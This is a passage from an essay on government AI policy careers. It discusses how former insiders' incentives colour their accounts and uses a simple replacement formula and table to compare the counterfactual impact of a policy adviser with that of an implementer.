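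It is harder to predict what people who leave unhappily will do. Civil servants remain bound by confidentiality after they leave, and criticising a former employer can make the next job harder to get, but anger also makes people write. Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, who appeared as witnesses alongside Irving in October, had left OpenAI and become public critics of how AI companies handle safety. Irving left on good terms and probably gives a rosier picture than a typical employee would. An equally frank post by someone whose papers ministers never read would be very useful.

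Former insiders' next jobs also affect what they say. Matt Clifford, who helped to design Sunak's taskforce, took a lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, according to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Lord Booth-Smith, who spoke for Anthropic at the October hearing, had been Sunak's chief of staff. Both probably know as much as anyone about who persuaded Sunak to take AI risk seriously in 2023, but they now have a commercial reason to be careful about what they say about it.

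### What the replacement would have done

Even if a researcher got every document and proved that a particular official caused a change, a job applicant would still need to know whether the next candidate for the official's job would have caused it too.

Let *B* be the benefit if the official succeeds, *g* the chance of success, and *r* the chance that, where the official succeeds, a replacement would have acted the same way. The official's counterfactual effect is then

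*E = g × B × (1 − r)*.

The hypothetical testing duty described at the beginning prevents 30 units of harm over three years. An adviser has a 10% chance of getting it adopted, so the advice has an expected value of 3 units, before subtracting what a replacement would have achieved. Once the duty exists, an implementer has an 80% chance of improving the tests. That improvement is worth a tenth of the duty's value, so the implementer's work has an expected value of 2.4 units.

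| Chance that the adviser's replacement acts the same way | Chance that the implementer's replacement acts the same way | Adviser's effect | Implementer's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 80% | 1.50 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.48 |

If *r*, the chance that a replacement would act the same way, is 50% for the implementer, the adviser has the larger effect only when the adviser's *r* is below 60%. At 55% the adviser's effect is 1.35, compared with the implementer's 1.2, and at 65% it is 1.05. Nobody can measure *r* that accurately for a White House post, so two sensible people could agree on everything else and still recommend different jobs.

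*r* depends on the runner-up's priorities as well as on the number of capable candidates. If the White House would otherwise have hired someone who wanted faster data center construction, *r* for a testing duty would be close to zero. For testers, *r* could be high in an institute that hires mainly people who worry about AI, and low in an agency that would leave the post unfilled if it couldn't hire a skilled tester.

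Applicants can sometimes learn something about *r* before they accept by asking who held the post before, how long it was vacant, what happened to the work in the meantime, and what sort of person the agency would hire if they declined. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a replacement would have done better. If the replacement would have spotted a flaw in the tests that the official missed, *E* is negative, and the official's own files would not show it.
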